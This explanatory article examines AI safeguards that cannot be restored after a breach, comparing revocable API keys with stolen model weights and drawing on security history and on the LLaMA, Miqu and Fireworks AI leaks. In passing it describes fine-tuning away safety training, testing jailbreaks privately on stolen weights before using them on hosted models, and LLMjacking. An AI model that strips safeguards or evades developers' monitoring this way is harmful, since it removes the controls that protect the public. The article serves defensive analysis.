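# AI safeguards that cannot be restored once breached

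## What makes the breach of a safeguard irreversible?

Some of the measures that keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems safe work only while something stays secret or unseen. Developers guard the files that contain their models, and exam writers keep test questions for models off the internet, because a model that has seen the answers can score well without having the skill. When such a secret gets out, people can sometimes restore the protection within an hour, and sometimes they never can. An *irreversible breach* is a failure after which nobody can restore the same safeguard, though another may replace it. Computer security engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, mostly by building systems in which people can change their secrets, but AI has introduced several valuable secrets that nobody can change.

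When a thief steals an API (application programming interface) key, the safeguard can be restored by revoking the key. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the servers that run a model. *API Key Best Practices*, a help page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens the key to a credit card number because anyone who has it can run up charges on the owner's account. Programmers often leak keys by accident when they publish code that contains them. GitHub, a site where many programmers publish code, scans public code for these keys and forwards any it finds to Anthropic, which revokes them and tells the owners (GitHub, 2024). This can take only minutes, and afterwards a thief who copied the key can no longer use it.

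In the other theft, the thief copies the model's *weights*, the learned numbers that determine how it turns a question into an answer. A large model has billions of them. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, the thief then needs computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan by which the numbers fit together. RAND put the cost of the computing power at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the stolen file. None of this requires the developer's help, so the stolen model will still run even if the developer changes every password.

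According to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time has leaked irreversibly. Outright theft is harder to document, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that they knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

### Hosted models and open weights

A *hosted model* is one that users can reach only through servers run by its developer or another provider. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) notes that after release a host can still monitor use, limit requests, cut off abusers, update the safeguards and withdraw the model. The host has none of these powers over a downloaded copy. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download, so its developer has given up these powers on purpose. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026)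 describes a spectrum of access, from in-house use to full release of weights, data and code, and places the critical boundary at the point where the weights become public. Theft can also move a hosted model across that boundary.

Much of what follows a breach involves *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data. Developers use it to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and anyone with the weights can use it to undo that training. Toh and Jain put the cost of doing so at a few hundred dollars. In *Security*, a talk on protecting AI data centres, Thiergart (2025) considers the theft of weights much worse than the loss of expensive intellectual property, because the thief can remove the safety training and the developer no longer controls who uses the model or for what.

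People who want forbidden help from a hosted model have to work from outside, usually with a *jailbreak*, an input that makes a model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. A universal jailbreak works across many requests. Training data, the text or images from which a model learns, may also contain secrets. It may include private records that the model can later reproduce. It may also include questions or answers from a *benchmark*, a set of test questions for measuring what models can do. This is called *benchmark contamination*, and it means that the model's score partly measures recall.

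### How a loss becomes permanent

Model weights are files, so anyone who obtains them can copy them. A website can take the weights down, but NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, points out that people who have already downloaded them can share them by other means, including peer-to-peer networks designed so that no single party controls them. The former owner can then only ask whoever has copies to delete them.

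A model can also absorb a secret. Training spreads each document's influence over the model's weights, numbers that also serve many other purposes, so developers can't simply delete the secret. They usually add a filter that blocks the offending output, but *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright, argues that this leaves the material in the weights, where an attacker can still extract it. Fine-tuning often does little better. Jain and colleagues, quoted in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), found that it typically adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that remain underneath, and that a little further training on a relevant task revives them. *Unlearning* aims to go deeper, changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data or knowledge had never been in its training, but Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have struggled to make it robust.

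A breach can also be irreversible because people remember what they learn. Deleting a post that contains a jailbreak does not make its thousand readers forget the wording. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) studies a more damaging example, the techniques and design know-how that make models better or cheaper to train. Some of the most valuable are so compact that they could leak through an overheard phone call. Thiergart makes the same point about secrets that fit in a couple of lines of code.

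A single incident may involve several of these routes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that a training recipe can exist as code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who wrote it. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the techniques that produced them. A company that recovers a stolen laptop may therefore have dealt with only one of the leaks.

### Four tests

How bad the position is after a breach depends on the answers to four questions:

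1. Can anyone find and destroy the copies?
2. Can the owner replace the secret so that old copies become worthless?
3. Does a copy lose value with time, and how fast?
4. Can people notice the harm and limit it elsewhere?

The API key and the weights both do badly on the first test, so ease of retrieval does not explain why the key recovers from a breach. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* says that programmers who have published a secret cannot remove it from copies of the project on other people's machines. They can only ask the holders of those copies to clean up. Trying to remove the secret may even make things worse, because rewriting the project's history shows anyone with an old copy where to look. A company that hosts downloads of the weights can delete them, but according to Bengio and colleagues this deters many casual users and fails against motivated ones.

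The theft of a secret is irreversible when the owner has no way to make the stolen copy useless. For a leaked API key, GitHub advises revoking or replacing the key before anything else, and adds that this "may be sufficient to solve your problem". Security engineers call the replacement *rotation*. It works because an API key has no value of its own and gives access only while the server's owner chooses to accept it. A weights file contains the model itself, which can be run without any server's approval. The developer can train a new model and guard it better, but the old one still works for anyone who has a copy. Weights are therefore *non-rotatable secrets*, like a fingerprint or a key fixed in hardware.

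An API key works until it is revoked, so Anthropic advises customers to rotate keys on a schedule, such as every 90 days. Rotation disables stolen copies even when nobody has noticed the theft. Stolen model weights can't be disabled this way, and the model is as capable a year later as on the day it was stolen. The thief only loses exclusive access to that level of capability as models that anyone can download catch up.

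Estimates of how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones depend on the measure used. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on its general index of capability. For cyber capabilities alone, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave a lag of six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. A competitor who stole a closed model would keep its advantage for roughly as long as this lag. The risk of misuse would remain after open models caught up, because the stolen model would be no safer and many more people would have an equally capable one, so defenders benefit from the delay only if they use it to prepare.

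The last test is whether anyone can detect and limit misuse while the secret is out. Every use of a stolen key passes through the provider's servers, so the owner can spot it in the logs, and a spending limit caps the bill. Customers who keep separate keys for separate purposes can shut down one without stopping the rest. With weights, even the theft may go unnoticed, because, as SecurityWeek points out, an intruder can copy the file and leave the original unaltered. The size of frontier weights helps somewhat. RAND notes that they run to terabytes, which makes copying easier to detect or prevent, and NTIA expects large models to depend more on commercial data centres, which can be sent takedown requests. Beyond that, others have to block the harmful use itself, for instance a company that screens orders for synthetic DNA or an employer that requires a second proof of identity at login. Bengio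 and colleagues find little concrete evidence so far on how well most such measures work against AI-related threats.

### Restoring, replacing and compensating

Rotation replaces the secret and restores the original protection, so that once again only the customer holds a string that the servers accept. After an irreversible breach, that protection cannot be restored, and only two weaker responses remain.

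One response to a breach is to replace the lost safeguard with another that does the same job. If a jailbreak for a hosted model becomes public, the host cannot make attackers forget it, but can train the model to resist the jailbreak and filter the model's inputs. Because everyone uses the same servers, the fix reaches all users at once. A filter that stops a model from printing private text it has memorised is also a replacement. A replacement may be better or worse than the original, and may itself need replacing later.

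The other response is to *compensate*, which means accepting that the safeguard is gone and reducing the damage elsewhere. For example, after a model is stolen, screening DNA orders makes one possible use of it harder, but doesn't bring the model back under control.

This distinction explains why the loss of a model's weights is so hard to remedy. Most replacement safeguards, such as filters, retraining and account bans, require control of the running model. Someone who has the weights can run a copy without the filter and ignore the update. The developer therefore loses one safeguard directly and, for that copy, the means of repairing most of the others, so it has to rely almost entirely on measures that compensate for the breach.

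### A matter of degree

Whether the breach of a safeguard is irreversible depends in practice on what somebody kept and what they are willing to pay. *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation* (2026) gives an exact definition for changes that further training makes to a model. A change is structurally irreversible if no general procedure *R* can recover the original model *f*₀ from the altered model *f*₁, so that *R*(*f*₁) ≡ *f*₀, without either a saved copy of the old weights or retraining. After the same change, a developer with a saved copy can restore the model as quickly as it can load a file, while a developer without one has to retrain it.

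A developer can in principle remove material that a model has absorbed by deleting the data and training again from the beginning, though for the largest models Bengio and colleagues put the cost of development in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Money cannot reliably undo a public release. A company may be able to recover the only copy from a departing employee's computer, but after a public release it would have to find every copy, and it could never prove that it had found the last. Know-how is an intermediate case because nobody can retrieve it, but it loses value over time. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write of a "shelf life", weeks for some innovations and years for others, after which independent discovery or a better technique has made the secret worth little. Unlike stolen weights, which are ready to run, a stolen technique also requires computing power, data and skilled engineers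 before it is useful.

Permanence is also separate from severity. A thief who uses a stolen password to copy a hospital's patient records does grave harm, even if the hospital restores the safeguard the same day by changing the password. Permanent losses of control that do little harm are also common. Developers give up control of a model's weights for good whenever they publish them, and many do so gladly, because researchers can then study the model, users can run it without sending private data to anyone, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Toh and Jain, who oppose open release of the most capable systems, accept it for weak ones because an unguarded copy can do only limited harm.

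NTIA judges such cases by *marginal risk*, the additional danger that available weights bring compared with closed models and with other technology such as search engines. By that measure, a permanent leak may matter very little if equally capable models are already free to download. But NTIA warns that the existence of other unsafe models does not make it wise to distribute one more. Bengio and colleagues add that each release may bring a risk that looks acceptable compared with what is already available, yet these small risks can accumulate into a large one. Permanence makes this problem worse because nobody can withdraw the models already released.

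## How does security practice protect secrets that cannot be changed?

Security engineers mostly try to avoid having secrets that cannot be changed. Their oldest rule comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published a survey of military ciphers in 1883. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) lists his six requirements for a good cipher. The most famous is that an enemy can steal the system without causing trouble, so security must rest on the key alone. Kerckhoffs also required that the correspondents be able to change the key easily. Petitcolas reads these two requirements as a rule that designers of any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each secret is a potential source of breakage.

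Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget the clause about changing the key. That clause explains why the key should be the secret part. An army that relies on a secret cipher machine has to redesign and reissue every machine after the enemy captures one, but if only the key is secret, it can pick a new key the next morning. Schneier (2004), in *The Non-Security of Secrecy*, argues that a secret cannot be recovered once lost, and that keys work because they are short and easy to change.

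Under Kerckhoffs's rule, a system should stay secure even if an attacker has everything except a short key. A developer cannot protect model weights this way, because the system itself is the secret the attacker wants.

### The cost of changing a key

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends limits on how long a key should be used. Its draft *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) suggests using a private key for digital signatures for one to three years at most, and a key that proves identity for no more than two years. Two computers that create a temporary key to set up a connection should use it only once. These limits are based mainly on the risk of theft, rather than the strength of the cipher. Barker and Barker reason that an intruder is more likely to reach a key within two years than within one, and that a key used for a shorter time exposes less if it is stolen.

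However, rotation only protects future data. A thief with an encryption key can still read whatever its owner encrypted with it before the theft. The cost of changing keys can also be "painfully high", according to Barker and Barker, for instance when an organisation must re-encrypt a very large database or replace keys held by people in many places. In those cases, they accept that the key will be used for longer and that its owner may have to spend more on guarding it.

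A certificate authority vouches for the identity of websites and other parties, and its root key is an extreme example of a secret that is hard to change. If a thief takes the key, everyone who relies on it has to install a new one, often through expensive physical procedures. Barker and Barker think this may justify elaborate precautions. The harder a secret is to change, then, the more its owner should do to protect it, and a secret that nobody can change calls for the most protection.

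### Stolen fingerprints

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM) disclosed that intruders had stolen the records of 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances. It first counted 1.1 million people whose fingerprints were stolen, then raised the count to 5.6 million on 23 September, after investigators found archived records containing fingerprint data that they had not analysed before (OPM, 2015). The office had therefore been holding the fingerprints of millions of people, which cannot be changed, without a full list of them.

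As Fortune (2015) pointed out, people can easily change a password but not a fingerprint. OPM told the public that thieves could do little with the stolen prints for now, but that this could change as technology evolves. A stolen fingerprint may gain value as forgers get better tools, unlike stolen know-how, which loses value as rivals catch up. Stolen model weights may also gain value, since later software and fine-tuning methods can draw more out of an old model.

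Fingerprints are used for more than logging in. Dilanian (2015), in *Millions more government fingerprints deemed stolen*, reported that US officials blamed Chinese espionage for the theft, and that it could help China identify American spies abroad. A spy can travel under a new name with a new passport, but a border guard who compares the spy's fingerprints with the stolen file could still find the old identity, regardless of any change to login systems.

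In 2001, Nalini Ratha, Jonathan Connell and Ruud Bolle of IBM proposed a way to keep fingerprint logins secure after a leak, under the name *cancelable biometrics*. The system stores the fingerprint's features, *f*, only in a distorted form, *T*ₖ(*f*), where the number *k* selects one of many distortions. When the owner returns, the system applies the same distortion to the new scan, *f*′, and accepts the person if *T*ₖ(*f*′) is close enough to the stored version. After a leak, the operator picks a new *k* and enrols everyone again, so the stolen version no longer matches anything even though the fingerprints haven't changed.

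Protecting a fingerprint takes more care than protecting a password. Websites usually store a password as a *hash*, a scrambled value that changes completely if a single letter of the password changes. Two scans of the same finger always differ slightly, so a fingerprint system needs a distortion that keeps similar scans similar. The distortion must also be hard to reverse, and nobody should be able to tell that templates made with different values of *k* come from the same finger. These requirements conflict because a distortion that hides more of the fingerprint tends to leave the system less to match, which causes more errors.

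Cancelable biometrics also has to be in place before the theft. The OPM thieves stole fingerprints, and anyone who has *f* can compute *T*ₖ(*f*) for whatever *k* the operator chooses next, or try to build a fake finger. The scheme exposes something changeable in place of a permanent secret, and it works only while the permanent secret stays hidden. A hosted model has the same arrangement, since users reach its permanent weights only through accounts and API keys that can be changed.

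### Secrets built into devices

High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), which Intel developed, encrypts video on its way from a player to a screen. Any licensed player must be able to agree on a key with any licensed screen without contacting a server. HDCP does this with a secret master table *M* of 40 rows and 40 columns. Each device has a public identity, a string of 40 zeros and ones. A player with identity *a* receives the private keys *u* = *Ma*, and a screen with identity *b* receives *v* = *M*ᵀ*b*, where *M*ᵀ is the table with rows and columns exchanged. When connected, the two devices swap identities, and each adds up the private keys that the other's identity picks out. The player gets *b*ᵀ*u* = *b*ᵀ*Ma* and the screen gets *a*ᵀ*v* = *a*ᵀ*M*ᵀ*b*, which are the same number, so the devices share a key.

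But anyone who knows *M* can make valid keys for any identity. In 2001 a group of cryptographers showed that an attacker could work out *M* by solving linear equations, given the private keys of about 40 suitable devices. In September 2010 someone published *M* online, and Intel confirmed that it was genuine.

HDCP could revoke devices through a blacklist of identities whose keys had leaked. The publication of *M* made the blacklist useless, because a pirate could now compute keys for identities that were not on it, including those of honest customers' televisions. Intel could not change *M* without cutting off the devices already in people's homes. Its remaining option was legal action, which it said it would take against makers of circumvention devices.

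The Advanced Access Content System (AACS), which encrypts films on Blu-ray discs, handled leaks better. It gives players different sets of keys, and every disc carries a block of data that any player can use to decrypt the film unless it has been revoked. To revoke a player, the licensing body puts a new block on future discs that doesn't work with that player's keys but still works with other players' keys. In 2007, after attackers extracted keys from programs that played discs on personal computers, the licensing body revoked those keys, and the programs' users had to install an update.

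Revocation in AACS stops leaked keys from opening new discs, but nobody can alter a disc already sold, so the leaked keys went on opening the old ones. Attackers also published a key for the new discs within weeks. The operators have to repeat revocation after every new extraction, and it does nothing about a film that someone has already decrypted and shared. Model weights resemble the film more than the player's key, so revocation, the best feature of AACS, would do little after a theft of weights.

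A device can also have a permanent weakness even if no secret has leaked. When a phone starts, it first runs a small program in read-only memory, the *boot code*, which checks that the next piece of software comes from the manufacturer. Engineers make this program unchangeable so that attackers can't tamper with it, but this also prevents the manufacturer from repairing it. In 2019 a researcher known as axi0mX published checkm8, an attack on the boot code of iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could correct the flaw only in new chips. A year earlier, researchers had published a similar flaw in the Nvidia chip inside the Nintendo Switch games console, and Nintendo could not fix it in consoles it had already sold.

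These flaws did less harm than the word "unfixable" suggests. An attacker using checkm8 needs the phone in hand and a cable, has to repeat the attack after every restart, and does not get the owner's passcode from it. The number of vulnerable phones also falls as people buy new ones, though old copies of an AI model do not wear out as phones do.

### Messages recorded today and read later

The content of encrypted messages already sent is a less obvious example of a secret that cannot be changed. An eavesdropper who cannot read an encrypted message can record it and wait for a stolen key, a better attack or a powerful quantum computer. Security engineers call this *harvest now, decrypt later*. Switching to stronger encryption later does not protect the recorded copy. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in 2023 that this practice could be devastating for information that has to stay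 secret for a long time.

*Forward secrecy* removes part of the danger by deleting secrets after use. Two computers create temporary keys for each conversation and delete them afterwards, so a thief who later steals either computer's long-term key cannot use it to decrypt recordings of earlier conversations. This does not help if someone breaks the mathematics behind the key exchange, because the attacker can then compute the private half of each temporary key from the public half, which is in the recording.

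How soon an organisation must act depends on three lengths of time, which Michele Mosca, a Canadian mathematician, combined into a simple inequality. Let *x* be the number of years for which data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to move to new encryption, and *z* the number of years until attackers can break the old kind. The organisation is in trouble if

*x* + *y* > *z*.

The organisation keeps using the old encryption until year *y*, and the last data it encrypts that way must stay secret for another *x* years.

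If *x* = 10, *y* = 5 and *z* = 8, then *x* + *y* is 15, which exceeds *z*. A message sent just before the migration ends must stay secret until year 15, but attackers can read it from year 8, so it is exposed for seven years. A message sent today must stay secret until year 10 and is exposed for two. Even an organisation that could migrate overnight (*y* = 0) would be too late to protect today's messages fully, because it should have finished two years ago. A faster migration still helps. If it takes one year instead of five, the longest exposure falls from seven years to three, and everything sent in the following four years is safe.

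The calculation is different for digital signatures, because recording an old signature does not help a forger. Devices only need to stop accepting the old kind before anyone can forge it, so they are at risk only if *y* is greater than *z*. If a router's boot code can check only one kind of signature, *y* is the router's remaining life. A router bought today and used for 12 years is at risk if *z* is 8.

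On 2 December, after AI companies had privately reported weaknesses in some cryptography now in use, the NSA (2026) told operators of US national security systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, methods designed to withstand quantum computers. It warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to read later. It singled out the signatures and hardware that devices use to check their own software, because these may be impossible to update after purchase. In *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026), security executive Keenan Skelly listed laptops, routers, firewalls and badge readers among the equipment that owners will have to replace. For systems that nobody can upgrade, the accompanying advice is to sort them by priority and monitor for weak cryptography in real time.

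Officials have been shortening *y* and *z* in their plans. *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the NSA once estimated new cryptography could take 20 years or more to reach all national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that an executive order earlier in 2026 moved the deadline for completing the federal transition from 2035 to 2030. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods.

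Some officials and experts did not treat the December warning as an emergency. A joint statement by US agencies, which Otto quotes, describes no "immediate and widespread threat". The experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they also advised businesses to move quickly. In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was at first surprised by the advice, because cryptographers have studied the new methods for less time and AI might find weaknesses in them too. Days earlier, Anthropic had published an attack that weakens the mathematics behind two of the new standards but does not break either standard in practice.

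That objection is a reason to migrate to systems that can be changed again. The NSA also wants systems with *cryptographic agility*, which Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, explains as the ability to swap out algorithms quickly when someone finds a new mathematical shortcut. The agency's list includes spare memory and processing power for algorithms that do not exist yet. Kerckhoffs wanted users to be able to change their keys, and the agency extends that rule to the whole method, in case it fails too.

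### Which rules carry over to AI

Engineers draw five design rules from cases like these: store less secret material, keep the secret in hardware that never releases it, split it among holders, give each holder a distinct copy that the issuer can revoke, and plan the replacement beforehand. They developed these rules mainly for keys, which are tiny, whereas a host has to use model weights constantly and in bulk. Test questions and training data fall somewhere between keys and weights.

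The rule of holding less suits training data best. Barker and Barker recommend destroying keys as soon as nobody needs them, and a developer can go further by removing private records before training, since a model cannot repeat records it was not trained on. Test writers can cut less, because a short test gives an imprecise score. If a model answers half the questions correctly, the standard error of its score is about 5 percentage points on a test of 100 questions and 1.6 points on one of 1,000. They can still limit how many people and companies see the questions. A developer can delete old versions of a model's weights, keep fewer copies and give fewer employees access. But it cannot trim the weights without changing the model, and a popular service needs copies on many machines.

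Banks and certificate authorities keep important keys in a *hardware security module*, a sealed device that uses the key without releasing it. A clerk sends in a document, the module sends back a signature, and no employee sees the key. This works because a key may be only 32 bytes long and the signature reveals practically nothing about it. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, and the host has to spread them over many chips, which read large parts of them for every word the model produces. Some AI chips can now decrypt data inside protected memory, which makes it hard for even the machine's operator to read. This protects against some thieves, but the chips, the software and the network between them all have to be secure. How strong the protection must be depends on the attacker, and RAND's five security levels are meant to grade attackers.

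Model weights are harder to smuggle out than cryptographic keys because they are much larger. A spy can read out a 32-byte key over the telephone, but a terabyte of weights takes more than eleven days to leave a data centre that limits its outgoing traffic to one megabyte a second. That limit is harder to enforce for a service with millions of users, because the model's ordinary answers add up to a large flow in which a slow theft might hide. A competitor can also copy some of the model's abilities by training another model on those answers, whereas properly made signatures do not reveal the key, however many are collected.

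Sealed hardware can keep test questions secret only if the model runs on it. An evaluator who tests a hosted model sends every question to the developer's servers and has to trust the developer not to keep them. If the evaluator runs the model on sealed machines instead, they can delete the questions afterwards, but the developer has to hand over the weights, which are harder to replace than the test. A machine that both parties trust and neither can open would solve this problem in principle. Sealed hardware can also protect the original training files, but not what the finished model has memorised, because the model's answers can reveal it.

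Splitting a secret is possible without giving any holder a usable piece. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the owner hides a secret *s* in a curve, for example

*f*(*t*) = *s* + *a*₁*t* + *a*₂*t*²,

with random *a*₁ and *a*₂, and gives five people one point each. Any three points determine the curve, and with it *s*. In the exact version, which uses arithmetic with a finite set of numbers, two points reveal nothing at all. The holders can also refresh their points from time to time by switching to a new random curve with the same *s*. A thief who steals two points in March and another in June then has three points that do not belong together. This comes close to rotation for a secret that cannot change: *s* stays the same for ever, but its stolen pieces expire.

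A developer can protect a stored backup of its weights by encrypting the file and splitting the key among several officers. It cannot easily run the model with the weights split, because although cryptographers can compute on a split secret, the holders must exchange so much data that the method is far too slow for a large model serving the public. Test writers can use a cruder kind of splitting, in which several institutions each hold some of the questions, so that one leak spoils only part of the test. Hospitals can likewise keep their own patient records and send only the results of local training to a shared model. No single break-in then exposes all the records, but the shared model may still memorise some of them.

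AACS is one example of using distinct copies, and Barker and Barker apply the same idea when they suggest using one key to protect the data of only one person or a few. The idea also works well for tests. An organiser can give each developer a different selection of questions, and if one developer's model does much better on its own selection than on the others, the organiser knows which questions to retire. The selections must be equally hard for this comparison to be useful. A data owner can plant a different invented record in each licensed copy, which may reveal who leaked the data but does not remove it from a trained model. Similarly, a mark in a copy of a model's weights may identify the customer who leaked it, but nobody can revoke the copy.

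Planning the replacement mostly means doing slow work early. Barker and Barker want a written recovery plan that names the people to notify and the people who will act, with an inventory of every key. Test writers can follow this almost literally by writing a second set of questions, checking that it is as hard as the first and showing it to no model until they need it. A developer can record which training data went into which model and keep a copy of the model saved before the sensitive material was added. This conflicts with the rule about holding less, because the saved model and the original data are two more things to steal. Weights cannot be replaced in this way, but a developer can still decide in advance who will investigate a theft, whom to warn and which outside defences to strengthen first, because these decisions are hard to make well in the days after a theft.

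## What can a developer still do after model weights get out?

A developer whose weights get out can still manage the model on its own servers as usual, but none of the controls that Toh and Jain list work on a copy held elsewhere.

| Lever | On the developer's servers | On a copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Logs show who asks for what | The developer receives no logs |
| Rate limits | A cap on requests slows bulk misuse | Only the holder's hardware sets a limit |
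| Bans | Closing an account shuts out its user | There is no account to close |
| Updated safeguards | One change reaches every user at once | The holder decides whether to install it |
| Withdrawal | Switching the model off ends its use | The copy keeps running |

Monitoring and blocking work best together. A developer that hosts its model can spot a new attack in its logs, block it, and then check the logs again to see whether attackers have found a way around the block. It cannot do this for a copy running elsewhere, because it never learns what people are trying.

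Updates are the only control that still partly works. A developer can publish a safer version and ask everyone to switch, but both the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio and colleagues warn that the developer cannot guarantee that users will do so, and that nobody can roll back all the existing copies. Companies that build products on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, so they have good reason to install a fix that protects them from attackers. Updates do little about deliberate misuse, because someone who uses the model to write malware has good reason not to install them. Withdrawing the hosted version after a theft is even less useful, since it takes the model away from paying customers and leaves the thief's copy running.

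A leak can also weaken the safeguards on the copies the developer still controls. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may use open weights to find vulnerabilities in similar closed models. Someone with stolen weights can try millions of prompts in private and use only the successful ones on the hosted service, which keeps the failed attempts out of the developer's logs. The developer can respond by retraining the hosted model so it no longer behaves exactly like the stolen one, and by relying more on separate filters that the thief does not have. These steps protect only the hosted service, but the developer can start them on the day it learns of the theft.

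People with outside copies can also compress them, merge them with other models or connect them to tools, and others can then download the result and alter it again. Toh and Jain argue that a safety evaluation of the original model therefore reveals little about the altered versions, and that each new upload makes it harder to establish who is responsible for what. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a later update to the first report, analysts have found numerous open-weight models that people had fine-tuned to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks. The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026. These figures count uploads, so they do not show how many people use the models or what for.

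### Who has the copy, and who knows

A weights file works the same way whether the developer published it, a customer leaked it or a thief took it. These cases differ in how many people have the file and whether the developer knows it is out.

When a developer publishes a model, everyone gets it at once, including the people who have to defend against its misuse. The developer can also test the model for publication beforehand and attach conditions to its release. According to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the full weights of its 2.8-trillion-parameter model Kimi K3 in 2026 under a restrictive licence. Such a licence can restrain a company that fears a lawsuit, but it does little to restrain an anonymous criminal.

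Theft is worse than an open release in several ways. Closed models are on average more capable than open ones, and Bengio and colleagues warn that stolen models might come without any of the mitigations that developers apply before an open release. Thieves also do not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to be careful. A thief may keep the weights private because they are worth more that way. This limits the number of copies and gives the police a small chance of recovering them all, but it also means that the developer may not know about the theft.

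The best-known leak involved LLaMA, a family of language models with up to 65 billion weights. Meta announced it in February 2023 and shared it with many outside researchers who applied for access. On 3 March someone posted a link on the message board 4chan to a torrent of the weights, a download in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another. Three days later Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies, and Hugging Face complied. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that fetched the weights, and GitHub took the program down. By then the programmer Georgi Gerganov had released software that could run the smaller LLaMA models on an ordinary laptop. Meta kept giving researchers access, and in July it released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use.

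In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that the French company Mistral AI offered only through its own service. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, soon confirmed that "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model. Mensch suggested on the download page that the uploader might consider giving credit, but did not demand the model's removal.

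Both companies reacted calmly to the leaks, and they had little reason for alarm. The models were modest even for their time, and both companies were publishing other models anyway. These cases are good evidence about how weights spread, but little evidence about how a developer would cope with the leak of a model that could do serious harm.

### The Fireworks AI breaches

A more recent case shows how hard it can be to tell whether weights have got out. Fireworks AI, a US company with more than 10,000 customers, runs models on its servers for other businesses. On 6 October 2026 it discovered that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, summarised in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company reported that the intruder had reached API keys and other secrets in a limited number of customer accounts. At that point it had no evidence of access to customers'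 models, datasets or training data.

On 9 November, after bringing in investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks reported that the October breach was worse than it had first said. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes Fireworks as saying that the breach affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customers. David describes the "incomplete models" as incomplete model weights.

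In a second intrusion, on 23 October, criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. The next day they went through the provider to get into those machines and run their own program. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that they gained access to datasets and other AI-related data, as well as invoices and payment histories. A story in Claims Journal cites a person familiar with the matter as saying that the breach included tens of thousands of files.

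The first bulletin was not necessarily careless. A company can have no evidence of access because nobody got in, because the intruder left few traces, or because investigators have not yet found them. Uber, one of the affected customers, told the authorities that someone had used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data, and David notes that Uber's alerts never fired. Intrusion-detection software may not react to someone who logs in with valid credentials. A developer may therefore spend weeks guessing whether its weights have been stolen, and it would be unwise to treat an initial report of "no evidence" as good news.

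Customers had the same trouble. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) gives the timeline for one customer, Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. On 2 November Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems the next morning and deleted everything it had stored with Fireworks on 4 November. On 6 November Fireworks warned that the intruders might also have reached customer data, and two days later Notion found users' AI chat transcripts in the affected set. Deleting the data may have prevented further theft, but it could not undo the copying that had already happened. Notion advised users to replace any passwords or API keys they had pasted into those chats, which was the only part of the loss that anyone could reverse.

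Fireworks' own repairs also could not affect any weights that someone had already copied. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), Fireworks revoked and replaced credentials, removed privileges that accounts did not need, closed off network routes and isolated the affected systems.

The value of an incomplete model to a thief depends on what is missing. If a company trained a model from scratch and the thief has only half of its layers, those layers are probably of little use without expensive further training. But many companies fine-tune a public model, and their private file may contain only the differences from the original. A thief who has those differences can download the rest. This could happen to customers of Fireworks, which specialises in serving open models, although the thief would then gain a specialised product rather than a new level of capability.

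Fireworks linked the October activity to *LLMjacking*, in which criminals break into a company's account with an AI provider and resell the access. Google's investigators, whom Greig quotes, saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day, and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. The criminals can use the model but don't have its weights, so the theft ends when the victim revokes the credentials.

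### Distillation

A competitor can obtain much of what a model does without taking its weights. In *distillation*, it sends a large number of questions to a hosted model, the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to give the same answers. If *x*ᵢ are the questions and *y*ᵢ the teacher's answers, training adjusts the student's weights *θ* to make

−Σᵢ log *p*_θ(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ)

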